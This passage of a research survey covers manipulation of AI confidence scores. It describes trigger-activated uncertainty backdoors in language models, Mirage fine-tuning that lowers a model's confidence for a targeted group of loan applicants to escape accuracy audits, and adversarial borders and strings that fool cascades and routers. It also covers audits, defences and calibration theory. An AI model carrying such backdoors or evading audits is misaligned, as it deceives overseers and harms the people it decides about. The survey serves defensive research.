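The researchers attacked four open models, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B. The training questions covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, common-sense inference and dialogue, and the test questions were about summarising documents. An attack succeeded on a question if it increased the model's uncertainty. The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of the option probabilities and by the size of a *conformal prediction set*, a list of options built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. Each measure gave a success rate, and they reported the lower one.

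With the fixed string, the success rate was 97.2% for Yi and 100% for the other three models. The other triggers also reached 100% in most settings, and accuracy stayed about the same. But any increase in uncertainty, however small, counts as a success, so these rates don't measure how many answers would fall below a given confidence threshold.

### Transfer and attempted defences

The backdoor usually still worked when the prompt changed. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, the success rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral and stayed at 100% for the other three. On medical exam questions with four options instead of six, it was 57.2% for Mistral and high for the others. A phrase with no special effect would raise the entropy on about half the questions by chance, so Mistral's backdoor may have barely worked on those questions.

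Zeng and colleagues tested three defences on Mistral.

| Defence | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Further training on 2,000 clean questions | 100% |
| Removing words that make the prompt less predictable | 98% |
| Removing the 20% of parameters closest to zero | 76.8% |

All the experiments lower the model's confidence, and all use multiple-choice questions. But an attacker could use the same training with a target distribution that puts all the probability on the model's own answer. This should make the model fully confident whenever the trigger is present, even when its answer is wrong, which would be more useful to someone who wants errors to pass a confidence threshold.

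### Research since 2024

Few researchers have followed this up. In September 2026, *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, by Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, still described work on manipulating a model's apparent uncertainty as a small body of research. Most later attacks, such as those of Obadinma and Zhu, alter the input, not the model.

Backdoor detectors have also concentrated on answers. *ConfGuard* (2025) looks for triggers that force a model to produce a particular sentence, which an uncertainty backdoor doesn't do. Testing with ordinary questions doesn't help either. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that agrees with a user's wrong suggestions whenever the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", and notes that a tester would have to guess the phrase. As the title indicates, the fine-tuned weights can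 reveal the trigger, but a customer who can only send queries doesn't have the weights.

### Lowering confidence for a chosen group

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender trains its model to report low confidence for them, says that their cases are too uncertain to decide, and sends them into a long review that many will abandon. The model's predictions about these applicants remain accurate, so an audit of accuracy would not detect the manipulation, and the lender can still use the predictions itself.

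The researchers call their training method *Mirage*. The institution picks a region of inputs, such as borrowers under 35 with low credit scores. Outside the region, the model trains normally, with the loss $-\log f(y\mid x)$, where $f(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the correct class $y$ for input $x$. Inside the region, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,t_\varepsilon)$ from the target distribution

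$$t_\varepsilon(\ell)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon+\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if }\ell=y\\[2mm]\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The small bonus $\varepsilon$ keeps the correct class ahead. With two classes and $\varepsilon=0.2$, for instance, the model learns to report a confidence of 0.60. The backdoor's training objective has its minimum at a distribution of the same form, with $\varepsilon=1/(1+\lambda)$ and the model's original answer in place of the correct class.

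### Why any network can hide such a region

Rabanser and colleagues also prove a theorem whose construction requires no training. For any feed-forward network and any box-shaped region, defined by lower and upper limits on some of the input features, someone can build a second network that gives the same outputs outside the box and adds a fixed amount of their choice to each class's raw score inside it.

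The proof constructs the extra neurons. Let $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, the usual operation of a neuron. For a lower limit $a$ and a small width $\delta$, the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-\delta)$$

is zero up to $a$, rises to $\delta$ and then stays there. A mirror-image expression detects values below the upper limit. Another neuron adds the two signals and subtracts nearly $2\delta$, so that it responds only when both are at or close to full strength. The network carries this response to its last layer and scales it by the chosen amounts. (The outputs of such a network cannot jump, so the change must build up across a margin at the edge of the box, but the margin can be as thin as the builder likes.)

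Suppose a loan model gives "repay" a raw score of 3 and "default" a score of 0, so its confidence in repayment is 0.95. Adding 2.6 to the score for "default" lowers this to 0.60 without changing the prediction. But for another applicant in the box, with scores of 2 and 0, the same addition would reverse the prediction. Mirage avoids this by training the model to give the correct class the highest score for each applicant.

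The theorem means that proving the network computed its outputs correctly is not enough, because the altered network is also a valid network. A proof that the institution followed a proper training procedure would rule out hand-built parameters. Rabanser and colleagues considered such proofs infeasible for all but simple models. This is changing, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models with up to 13 billion parameters. However, a proof of training does little to show that the training data was not manipulated, and Rabanser and colleagues note that manipulated data could have a similar effect to Mirage.

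### Results on five datasets

In the experiments, the institution trains a model, calibrates it, and then fine-tunes it with Mirage. The five datasets are artificial points in a plane, CIFAR-100 images grouped into 20 broad categories, faces sorted into 12 age groups (UTKFace), loans labeled by whether they were repaid (Credit), and census records that show whether someone earns over $50,000 (Adult).

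| Data | Targeted region | Share of data | Target confidence | Accuracy in region, before and after | ECE, before and after | Gap in affected bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | A rectangle | 5.3% | 0.43 | 100%, 100% | 0.033, 0.091 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | Willow trees | 1.0% | 0.19 | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |
| UTKFace | White men | 22.9% | 0.22 | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
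| Credit | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 0.60 | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Adult | Married, in a professional job | 8.4% | 0.55 | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |

Accuracy hardly changed, either in the region or overall. The last column gives the difference between confidence and accuracy in the confidence bin that the attack targets. The manipulation is visible in that bin, where the model's accuracy is far higher than its confidence.

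When the researchers set the bonus $\varepsilon$ to zero, the model often picked the wrong class, and accuracy on willows fell from 92% to 6%, which any accuracy audit would reveal. A large $\varepsilon$ makes the attack harder to detect but less useful. At $\varepsilon=0.8$, the gap for CIFAR-100 shrank from 0.58 to 0.12, but the targeted images' scores overlapped more with those of other images, so a threshold no longer separated them cleanly.

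The ECE for CIFAR-100 rose by 0.116, but the willows are only 1% of the images, and changing their scores can change the ECE by at most 0.02. The fine-tuning must therefore have disturbed the model's confidence on other images too. A more careful attacker might avoid this side effect, so the gap in the affected bin is better evidence of the attack than the rise in ECE.

### An audit that keeps the model secret

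Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor measure the model's calibration on a *reference dataset*, a set of cases with known outcomes. The institution doesn't want to reveal its model, and the auditor can't simply trust the institution's reported scores. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the institution convince the auditor, without revealing the model's parameters, that the model's calibration error on these cases is acceptable.

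1. The institution publishes a *commitment* to its model, a code that hides the parameters but that the institution cannot later match to a different model.
2. For each reference case, it proves that the committed model produced the probabilities used in the audit, without disclosing them.
3. The protocol sorts the cases into confidence bins and adds up the confidence and the correct answers in each, still in hidden form.
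4. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every bin is below a public tolerance $\alpha$.

The audit protects customers only if they get the audited model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways a provider could save money by secretly running a different model, such as a smaller one or one with less precise weights. Customers therefore need each decision to come with a proof that the committed model produced it.

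Setting the tolerance is difficult. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might accept an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03. At 0.03, the honest image models would fail and the manipulated Credit and Adult models would pass. Testing each bin separately would catch both manipulated models at that tolerance. But in a bin of 100 cases with confidence near 0.6, chance alone produces a typical gap of about 0.05 between confidence and accuracy, so honest models would often fail too. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failed audit should lead to an investigation but doesn't prove manipulation, since models can be miscalibrated for innocent reasons.

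### The cost of the proofs

On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case for Credit and 0.73 seconds for Adult, or about one hour for the full Credit reference set and two hours for Adult's. For the face model, the researchers estimated that each image would require 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication, so the 4,741 reference images would take 18 days.

Proofs for language models have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model with zkLLM, a system from 2024. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) needed 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor for a 32-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens, and cost 6.4 cents. An audit with 10,000 questions of that length would cost about $640. Sable doesn't hide the model's weights, so it suits open models. Solberg also describes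 Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights and processes about 111 tokens per second on a 400-billion-parameter model.

Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's tests, this version's most likely next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time, so an audit of the whole-number version may not describe the model customers use. FlashProve-Next avoids this problem by spot-checking the provider's normal computation, but its first version does not cover the token probabilities a customer might receive as confidence scores.

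### The auditor has to choose questions too

Even a perfect proof covers only the cases in the reference set. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases from that set, the gap shrank on every dataset. Once they had removed all of these cases, only slight underconfidence remained, probably because the attack also affects similar cases just outside the region.

The Credit figures show roughly how quickly the evidence shrinks when a reference set contains fewer targeted borrowers. These borrowers have a confidence of about 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.94, a gap of 0.34, but the gap for their whole bin is only 0.11. If the other borrowers in the bin are well calibrated, the targeted ones make up about a third of it. With a tenth as many of them, the bin's gap would be about 0.02, which could easily pass an audit. An auditor who tested the targeted group separately would see the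 full 0.34, and about 20 borrowers would be enough to put that gap three standard errors above zero.

An institution might also hide the gap by offsetting the underconfident answers with overconfident ones in the same bin. If it gave a confidence of 0.60 to predictions that are right only half the time, it would need about 3.4 of them to offset each targeted borrower. The experiments did not include this evasion, but testing the targeted borrowers separately would reveal the gap.

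The institution must not know the reference cases in advance, because a model can pass an audit on data its supplier has seen and still behave badly on new data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) therefore require the supplier to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh cases. They calculate that in an accuracy audit with 10,000 cases, a model whose true error rate is more than 4 percentage points above the permitted rate has less than a 0.1% chance of passing.

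This guarantee applies to the average over the distribution the auditor samples from. If the targeted group is one applicant in 1,000, then 10,000 fresh cases will include only about ten of its members, scattered among the rest. The auditor has to guess which combinations of age, credit score and loan purpose to examine, or use a search like those described earlier, with a reward for underconfidence.

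*FairZK* (2025) uses a model's parameters and summary information about the inputs to prove that the model is fair, without reference cases. An auditor cannot measure calibration this way, because measuring calibration requires cases with known outcomes.

A secret trigger phrase is the hardest case for the auditor. Ordinary questions almost never contain the phrase, so the model would look well calibrated even on a very large random sample. If the institution writes the prompts, it can add the phrase for the people it wants to turn away. An auditor could look for this by testing the model on real prompts from cases the institution declined to decide, if the institution hands them over unaltered.

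## When systems and people act on the score

Operators often use confidence scores to save money. In a *cascade*, a cheap, weak model answers every question first, and the system calls a stronger, more expensive model only when the weak one's confidence is low. If $c$ is the weak model's confidence and $t$ is the acceptance threshold, the rule is

$$\text{final answer}=\begin{cases}\text{the weak model's answer} & \text{if } c\ge t\\ \text{the strong model's answer} & \text{if } c<t\end{cases}$$

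The operator usually sets $t$ using ordinary questions, so that a planned share of them goes to the strong model. An adversary can do damage by raising or lowering $c$.

### The cost of a wrong score in a cascade

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives a formula for the average cost per question. If a call to the weak model costs 1 unit, a call to the strong model costs $R$ units, and a share $r$ of questions also goes to the strong model, the average is $1+rR$.

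In a hypothetical example, $R=20$ and $r=0.2$, so the cascade costs 5 units per question, a quarter of what the strong model alone would cost. On the questions the weak model keeps, its error rate is 5%, and the strong model's would be 3%. On the questions passed to the strong model, the weak model's error rate would be 80%, and the strong model's is 25%.

| | Average cost | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
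| No attack | 5 | 9.0% |
| Every score pushed below the threshold | 21 | 7.4% |
| Every score pushed above the threshold | 1 | 20.0% |

Pushing scores down hurts the operator and slightly helps the users. If attackers send a share $s$ of the questions, the average cost is $5+16s$, so a 10% share raises it by 32%. The cascade remains cheaper than using the strong model for everything until attackers send about 94% of the questions. However, a company that sells answers at a fixed price would lose money on each attacked question.

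Raising the confidence scores more than doubles the errors and cuts spending by 80%. An operator who monitors only spending might mistake this for an improvement.

Someone who cannot alter any input can still cause some of these effects by choosing which questions to ask. Questions that are hard for the weak model increase the bill, and questions from areas where the model is overconfident get wrong answers accepted.

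### An image border that forces the expensive model

*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants the strong model's answers at the weak model's price. The user adds a patterned border, 16 pixels wide, to each image sent with a question. The original image shrinks to fit inside the border, which takes up about 14% of the resulting picture but hides none of the original.

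The attacker needs access to a copy of the weak model, which is easy if its weights are public. The attacker doesn't have to know how the cascade measures confidence or where the threshold is, because the attack flattens the probabilities that most confidence scores are based on.

1. The weak model answers a set of training questions about unaltered images. At each token it computes raw scores $z$ for all possible next tokens.
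2. The attacker applies temperature scaling, dividing these scores by a constant $T$ of 3 or 4. With $T=3$, for example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. The order stays the same.
3. The attacker adjusts the border until the model's probabilities for the bordered images match these flattened ones as closely as possible, averaged over all the training questions.

The same border then works on new images without further work. Keeping the order of the tokens was important. When Liu and colleagues aimed for equal probabilities instead, the cascade was slightly less accurate on one dataset than without an attack, so the user would have gained nothing.

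They tested cascades built from two families of open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, on multiple-choice questions about images from the MMBench, MMMU and ScienceQA datasets. These are the average confidence scores on MMMU before and after the attack.

| Confidence measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
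| Word overlap among five sampled replies | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

The attack sent nearly all questions to the strong model at most thresholds, even when the operator had planned to send only a small share. Blurring the images had almost no effect, and prompting the weak model to argue against its own first choice had a moderate effect. The attack raised the cascade's accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points when the threshold was meant to send 10% of questions to the strong model and the score was the option's probability. On MMBench, the Gemma cascade went from 87 to 105 right answers out of 117.

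A border trained on MMBench also worked almost perfectly on the other two datasets. The researchers also swapped in a strong model from the other family. They kept the same weak model in these transfer tests, so the results don't show whether a border made for one weak model would fool another.

Compressing the images, adding noise and reducing the number of colours all failed to stop the attack, although compression weakened it. Cropping the outer 16 pixels would remove the border, but an attacker could respond by spreading the pattern over the whole image. In one test, that version raised accuracy on MMBench almost as much. Unusually low scores may be a better sign of an attack. If a model divides all its probability among ten options, the most likely one gets at least 0.10, so an average of 0.04 means that much of the probability has gone to tokens that are not options. An operator could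 flag such scores, but attackers could avoid detection by settling for a smaller drop.

### Attacking the answer and the decision together

Many cascades get the confidence score from a separate small language model, the *decision module*, which reads the question and the weak model's answer and decides whether to stop. This complicates an attack on accuracy. If the attacker makes only the weak model err, the decision module may reject the answer and pass the question on. If the attacker manipulates only the decision module, it may accept an answer that is right anyway.

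Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attack both the weak model and the decision module by adding text to the end of the question. Their algorithm alternates between searching for text that makes the weak model answer wrongly and text that steers the decision module. The second search favors text that leaves the weak model's answers unchanged, so that it doesn't undo the errors already caused. The attacker picks a number $p$, the share of wrong answers they still want sent to the strong model. At $p=0$ the wrong answers stop at the weak model, and at $p=1$ everything goes on to the strong one.

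Against cascades whose internals the attacker knows, the results on three text-classification datasets were as follows. Cost is the average token cost.

| Data | No attack | Attack with $p=0$ | Attack with $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 78.0% right, cost 13.4 | 23.0%, 7.3 | 63.0%, 22.5 |
| Overruling | 71.0% right, cost 14.1 | 21.0%, 4.8 | 67.5%, 19.5 |
| AG News | 78.0% right, cost 17.4 | 19.5%, 5.8 | 70.5%, 24.2 |

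The results match the hypothetical example, except that the attack also makes the answers worse. Across all their experiments, Sun and colleagues report accuracy losses of up to 84.6% and cost increases of up to 148.9%. These are relative changes, so the fall from 78% to 23% on Headlines counts as a 71% loss.

Text prepared on one cascade also worked on others, including cascades of commercial models that the attacker could not inspect. With $p=0$, the commercial cascades lost 15.5 to 19.5 percentage points of accuracy, while their strong models lost 3 to 7.5 points when used alone. The cascades' costs fell by 15% to 45%.

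Sun and colleagues argue that a cascade is inherently more fragile than its strongest model. In a two-model cascade that keeps a share $a$ of the questions at the weak model,

$$\text{cascade error}-\text{strong model's error}=a\,(e_w-e_s)$$

where $e_w$ and $e_s$ are the two models' error rates on the questions the weak model keeps. In the example above, the gap is $0.8\times(0.05-0.03)$, or 1.6 percentage points, and pushing every score above the threshold widens it to 12.6. The argument assumes that the strong model is better on the questions the weak model keeps. This is usually reasonable but not guaranteed. One of their own cascades got 78% right before the attack, compared with 76% for its strong model.

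None of the tested defences worked well. Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the attack text raised accuracy on Headlines from 23% to only 29%. Three filters that trim suspicious text raised it to between 41.5% and 50%. At its strictest setting, the most effective filter caught 79% of the attacks but also interfered with 46% of ordinary questions.

### Routers that judge the question alone

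A *router* scores how difficult a question looks before any model answers it, and sends questions that score above a threshold to the strong model. The score is therefore a prediction about the question rather than confidence in an answer, so an attacker can manipulate it without influencing the weak model.

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find short strings of tokens that make any question look difficult to a router. The search starts with a string of identical tokens. In each round, it picks one position at random, tries 32 random replacements and keeps whichever gives the highest score. The search doesn't use any questions, so the attacker can later put the same string in front of every question. Finding a string took an average of 6 to 31 minutes on one graphics processor, depending on the router.

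They tested four open routers on three sets of questions. The routers sent 43% to 81% of ordinary questions to the strong model, and 88% to 100% when the string was added. On school maths problems, where the strong model was much better, adding the string raised accuracy from 44–50% to 63–67%. Telling the router to treat the question as complex did not work well. Strings made for one router also worked on others, and commercial routers were vulnerable too.

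A router can go wrong without any attack. When the researchers set the threshold using general chat questions, the routers sent about 98% of the exam and maths questions to the strong model, so a user who asked only such questions would get the strong model nearly every time. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each group of questions.

Filtering out unnatural text is not a lasting defence, because Shafran and colleagues also found strings that read more naturally and still worked. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that compares each new question with several ordinary ones and decides by majority vote whether it belongs with them. They report that it caught over 99% of existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary questions. If one question in 1,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 2.5% would mean about 25 false alarms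 for each attack. An attacker who can test against the detector might also find strings that evade it, as happened with the filters for unnatural text.

Zhang and colleagues also consider an attacker who intercepts other people's questions and makes difficult ones look easy, so that the weak model answers them. This is similar to pushing confidence above the threshold. Routers were less vulnerable to this attack than to attacks that raise costs, which put the router's savings at risk. The paper cites an estimate that the router in GPT-5 saves OpenAI about $1.86 billion a year.

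### People who see a misleading score

People also use confidence scores to decide which answers to accept. Obadinma and colleagues mention models that screen calls to child-maltreatment hotlines as a case where skewed scores could do harm. Unlike a cascade, a person may notice the scores are wrong, but experiments suggest most people don't unless someone tells them which answers were right.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants first chose one of three cities. They then saw an AI's suggestion and its stated confidence as a percentage, and made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

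| Average confidence shown | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI | Participants who noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points | (no bias) |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Participants followed the AI's bad advice 41% of the time when the AI was overconfident and 28% of the time when it was calibrated. Adding ten points to the displayed score therefore made participants accept noticeably more errors, and only about a quarter of those misled could tell.

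In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants during practice whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and which of its answers were right. About three quarters now recognised the problem. They followed less bad advice from the overconfident AI, but they also rejected more of its good advice, and their final results did not improve significantly. The warning lowered their trust in the AI's predictions as well as in its scores, even though the predictions were as accurate as before and participants could have corrected for the overconfidence by subtracting ten points from each score.

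### How a few confident errors damage trust

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people learn the truth after every answer. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. For each one, they said whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then saw the result. The questions had made-up premises so that nobody could look up the answers.

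One group saw only answers with normal scores. A second group saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal ones. After the errors, the second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for the first group, and correctly judged 78% of the answers, compared with 89%. Five right answers with very low confidence did less damage.

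The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. Earnings are totals from the 19th question on.

| Confident errors | Earnings | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents |
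| 9 | 118 cents | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents |

The drop in bets after a single error was not statistically significant. After five errors, earnings were 24% lower, and bets had not recovered by the last 20 questions. The distrust also spread between topics. When the AI made confident errors only on maths questions or only on trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that topic and 0.5 cents on the other.

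The experiment probably exaggerates how quickly trust collapses in practice, because its normal scores were unusually informative. Right answers had scores between 45% and 85% and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so any answer above 55% was certain to be right. Trusting every answer with a score of at least 45% would have been correct about 91% of the time, and the first group came close to that. A wrong answer at 90% broke a rule that had never failed, whereas someone using a real model would already have seen a few confident errors.

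These results suggest two attacks on people. An adversary who wants users to accept errors would raise the scores where users rarely learn the truth. Planting a few confident errors that users will quickly discover can instead drive them to abandon a useful system.

Even feedback that a language model is unhelpful doesn't always make people cautious. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, without feedback, consistently unhelpful models still changed people's minds in 89% of the final trials when people were unsure of their first answer, and in 44% when they were confident. Reliance fell to about chance, 21%, only when people were confident at first and received feedback that the model was unhelpful.

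A displayed score can also affect people's confidence in themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* reports that people given wrong advice with high confidence were right 40% of the time, and their own confidence averaged 63%. When the wrong advice came with low confidence, the figures were 45% and 56%. The scenarios differed in other ways and the effect on accuracy fell just short of statistical significance, so this is weak evidence. But if reviewers' certainty rises with the model's, asking them how sure they are is not an independent check.

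### Wrong suggestions in breast imaging

Medical studies show how far experts will follow wrong advice, although they haven't isolated the effect of a confidence score. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

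| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The design resembles a plan an adversary could follow, since readers can come to trust the system on some cases and it then fails on others. But 12 errors in 40 cases is a high rate, and the readers were not told the result after each case.

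*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee doctors saw a language model's risk estimates. When the estimate was wrong, their classification of the images did not get significantly worse, but their treatment recommendations did. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the recommendation to follow the wrong estimate. An audit that checked only their image classifications would have missed most of the harm.

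### Which safeguard stops which adversary

Operators can protect a threshold in several ways, and how well each works depends on whether the adversary chooses questions, alters inputs or supplies the model.

| Safeguard | Chosen questions | Altered inputs | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second signal from the same model | Weak against errors the model repeats | Helps if the attack moves only one signal | Weak, since training can alter both |
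| Second model | Helps unless the models share the error | Helps unless the attack transfers | Helps if the supplier is independent |
| Random human checks above the threshold | Finds the errors if sampled by user or topic | Same | Same, but can miss a rare trigger |
| Limit on repeated queries | Slows the search for errors | Stops searches on the live system only | No effect |
| Hiding the score | Little effect if the chooser can check answers | Slows searches that use the score | No effect |

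**A second signal.** Suppose the operator accepts an answer only if two signals are both high. An attacker who wants errors accepted must then raise both, but one who wants to force calls to the strong model needs to lower only one. If the operator instead accepts an answer when either signal is high, the first attacker needs to raise only one and the second must lower both. The operator therefore has to decide which attack would be worse. A second signal from the same weak model may not help against forced calls to the strong model under either rule, because the image border lowered all three signals at once.

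A second signal can also use up the savings. Pishehvar and colleagues tested agreement among a small model's repeated samples, which separated right from wrong answers well on school maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.87. If the system draws $k$ samples for every question, the cascade is cheaper than always using the strong model only when

$$R>\frac{k}{1-r}$$

With ten samples and 20% of questions going to the strong model, $R$ must exceed 12.5. At $R=20$, the average cost rises from 5 units to 14. Asking a different model also costs extra, and it doesn't catch errors that both models make, such as those caused by missing definitions.

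Checking a random sample of the answers accepted above a confidence threshold can catch errors that reviewers miss when they read only the low-confidence ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) illustrates how precise such a check can be. Jev, the model designed to report its own confidence, gave 728 answers a score of 1.00 in a Portuguese test, and four were wrong. This puts the true error rate between about 0.15% and 1.4%, with 95% confidence.

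An average over all users can hide a single exploiter. If one user accounts for 1% of the accepted answers and 40% of that user's answers are wrong, the overall error rate rises from 0.55% to about 0.94%, well inside that range. Checking 20 of that user's answers would reveal about eight errors. Operators should sample by user and by topic as well as overall. These checks detect an attack only after the system has accepted some wrong answers, so they suit decisions that can still be reversed.

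Limiting near-identical inputs slows attackers who have to search on the live system. It does nothing against a border or string that the attacker has prepared on another copy of the model, because the attacker then needs only one query per question.

A limit on calls to the strong model works better against forced deferral. In the example, allowing each user 20 such calls per 100 questions keeps the average cost at or below the planned 5 units, no matter how the user lowers the scores. Shafran and colleagues suggest watching for users whose questions go to the strong model unusually often. Both measures would also affect honest users with hard questions, such as those whose maths problems went to the strong model 98% of the time. Charging extra for the strong model would be fairer and would remove the motive to get it at the weak model's price.

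Even if the operator hides the score from users, response times can reveal part of it, and the border attack doesn't require it. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, response times fell into two clusters, one for questions that stopped at the weak model and one for those that went on. A user who timed the responses could often tell which side of the threshold a score was on.

Hiding the score from the people who make decisions protects them from inflated scores and may barely reduce the accuracy of their decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which scores made people's trust more appropriate but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result for hedged wording, which led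 people to accept fewer answers but didn't make people more accurate.

More detailed displays of uncertainty have their own risks. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, while marking the uncertainty of the relations in an answer made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches. An adversary who controls such a display could use it to discourage people from checking the answer. Having people commit to their own answer first is not enough to protect them either, since Li and colleagues' participants did so and the inflated scores still misled them.

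## Calibration guarantees against an opponent

Two bodies of theory limit how wrong confidence scores can become, whereas the safeguards in the previous section only make attacks harder. One treats scoring as a repeated game against an opponent who decides whether each answer will be right. The other, multicalibration, requires the scores to be accurate within many overlapping groups of questions. Both concern the choice of cases, unlike the certified bounds described earlier, which limit how far a small change to an input can move a score.

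### The forecasting game

The game comes from the study of weather forecasts. For confidence scores, the forecaster is a program that attaches a score to each of a model's answers, and the opponent is a user who picks the questions. In round $t$, the program commits to a score $p_t$, and the user picks a question that the model will answer correctly ($y_t=1$) or incorrectly ($y_t=0$). Each then learns what the other chose. After $T$ rounds, the cumulative calibration error is

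$$\mathrm{CalErr}(T)=\sum_{p}\Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(p-y_t)\Big|$$

For each score $p$, the inner sum is the difference between the number of correct answers expected at that score and the actual number. Dividing the total by $T$ gives the ECE with a separate bin for every score. Real users can't produce right and wrong answers at will, so a program that does well in this game should do at least as well against them, provided the rules of the game hold.

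Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, and Dawid, in the same year, proved that no fixed rule for calculating scores is calibrated against every opponent. The user can defeat any such rule by working out the next score in advance, then picking a question that the model will get right if the score is at most 0.5 and wrong if it is higher. Six rounds might go like this.

| Round | Score | Model's answer |
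|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | right |
| 2 | 0.7 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.5 | right |
| 4 | 0.6 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.4 | right |
| 6 | 0.6 | wrong |

Both answers with score 0.5 were right, so that score contributes $|2\times0.5-2|=1$ to the cumulative error. The scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 contribute 0.6, 1.2 and 0.7. The total is 3.5 over six answers, which gives an ECE of 0.58. Every answer adds at least 0.5 to the total no matter how the program adjusts its scores, so the ECE never falls below 0.5.

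### Randomised scores

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a program can be calibrated in the long run against any opponent if it picks its scores partly at random. In *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), Gupta and Ramdas describe a simple method that Foster published in 1999. The program has a fixed list of scores, such as 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, and records how often the answers with each score were right.

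1. If the record for some score is accurate to within 0.05, the program uses that score.
2. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring scores such that answers with the lower score were right too often and answers with the higher score were right too rarely. It picks one of the two at random.

Step 2 always finds such a pair. If the record for the lowest score is off, its answers must have been right too often, because accuracy can't fall below zero. If the record for the highest score is off, its answers must have been right too rarely, because accuracy can't exceed one. The direction of the error therefore has to switch somewhere between them.

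Suppose the pair is 0.45 and 0.55, and the program tosses a fair coin (a simplification of Foster's method). The table shows how much the cumulative error changes.

| Next answer | Program draws 0.45 | Program draws 0.55 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.55 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| Wrong | −0.45 | +0.55 | +0.05 |

The user no longer gains anything by choosing one result over the other. The error grows by 0.05 per round on average, compared with at least 0.5 for a fixed rule. The increase of 0.05 is half the distance between neighbouring scores, so spacing the scores more closely would reduce it.

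### How small the error can get

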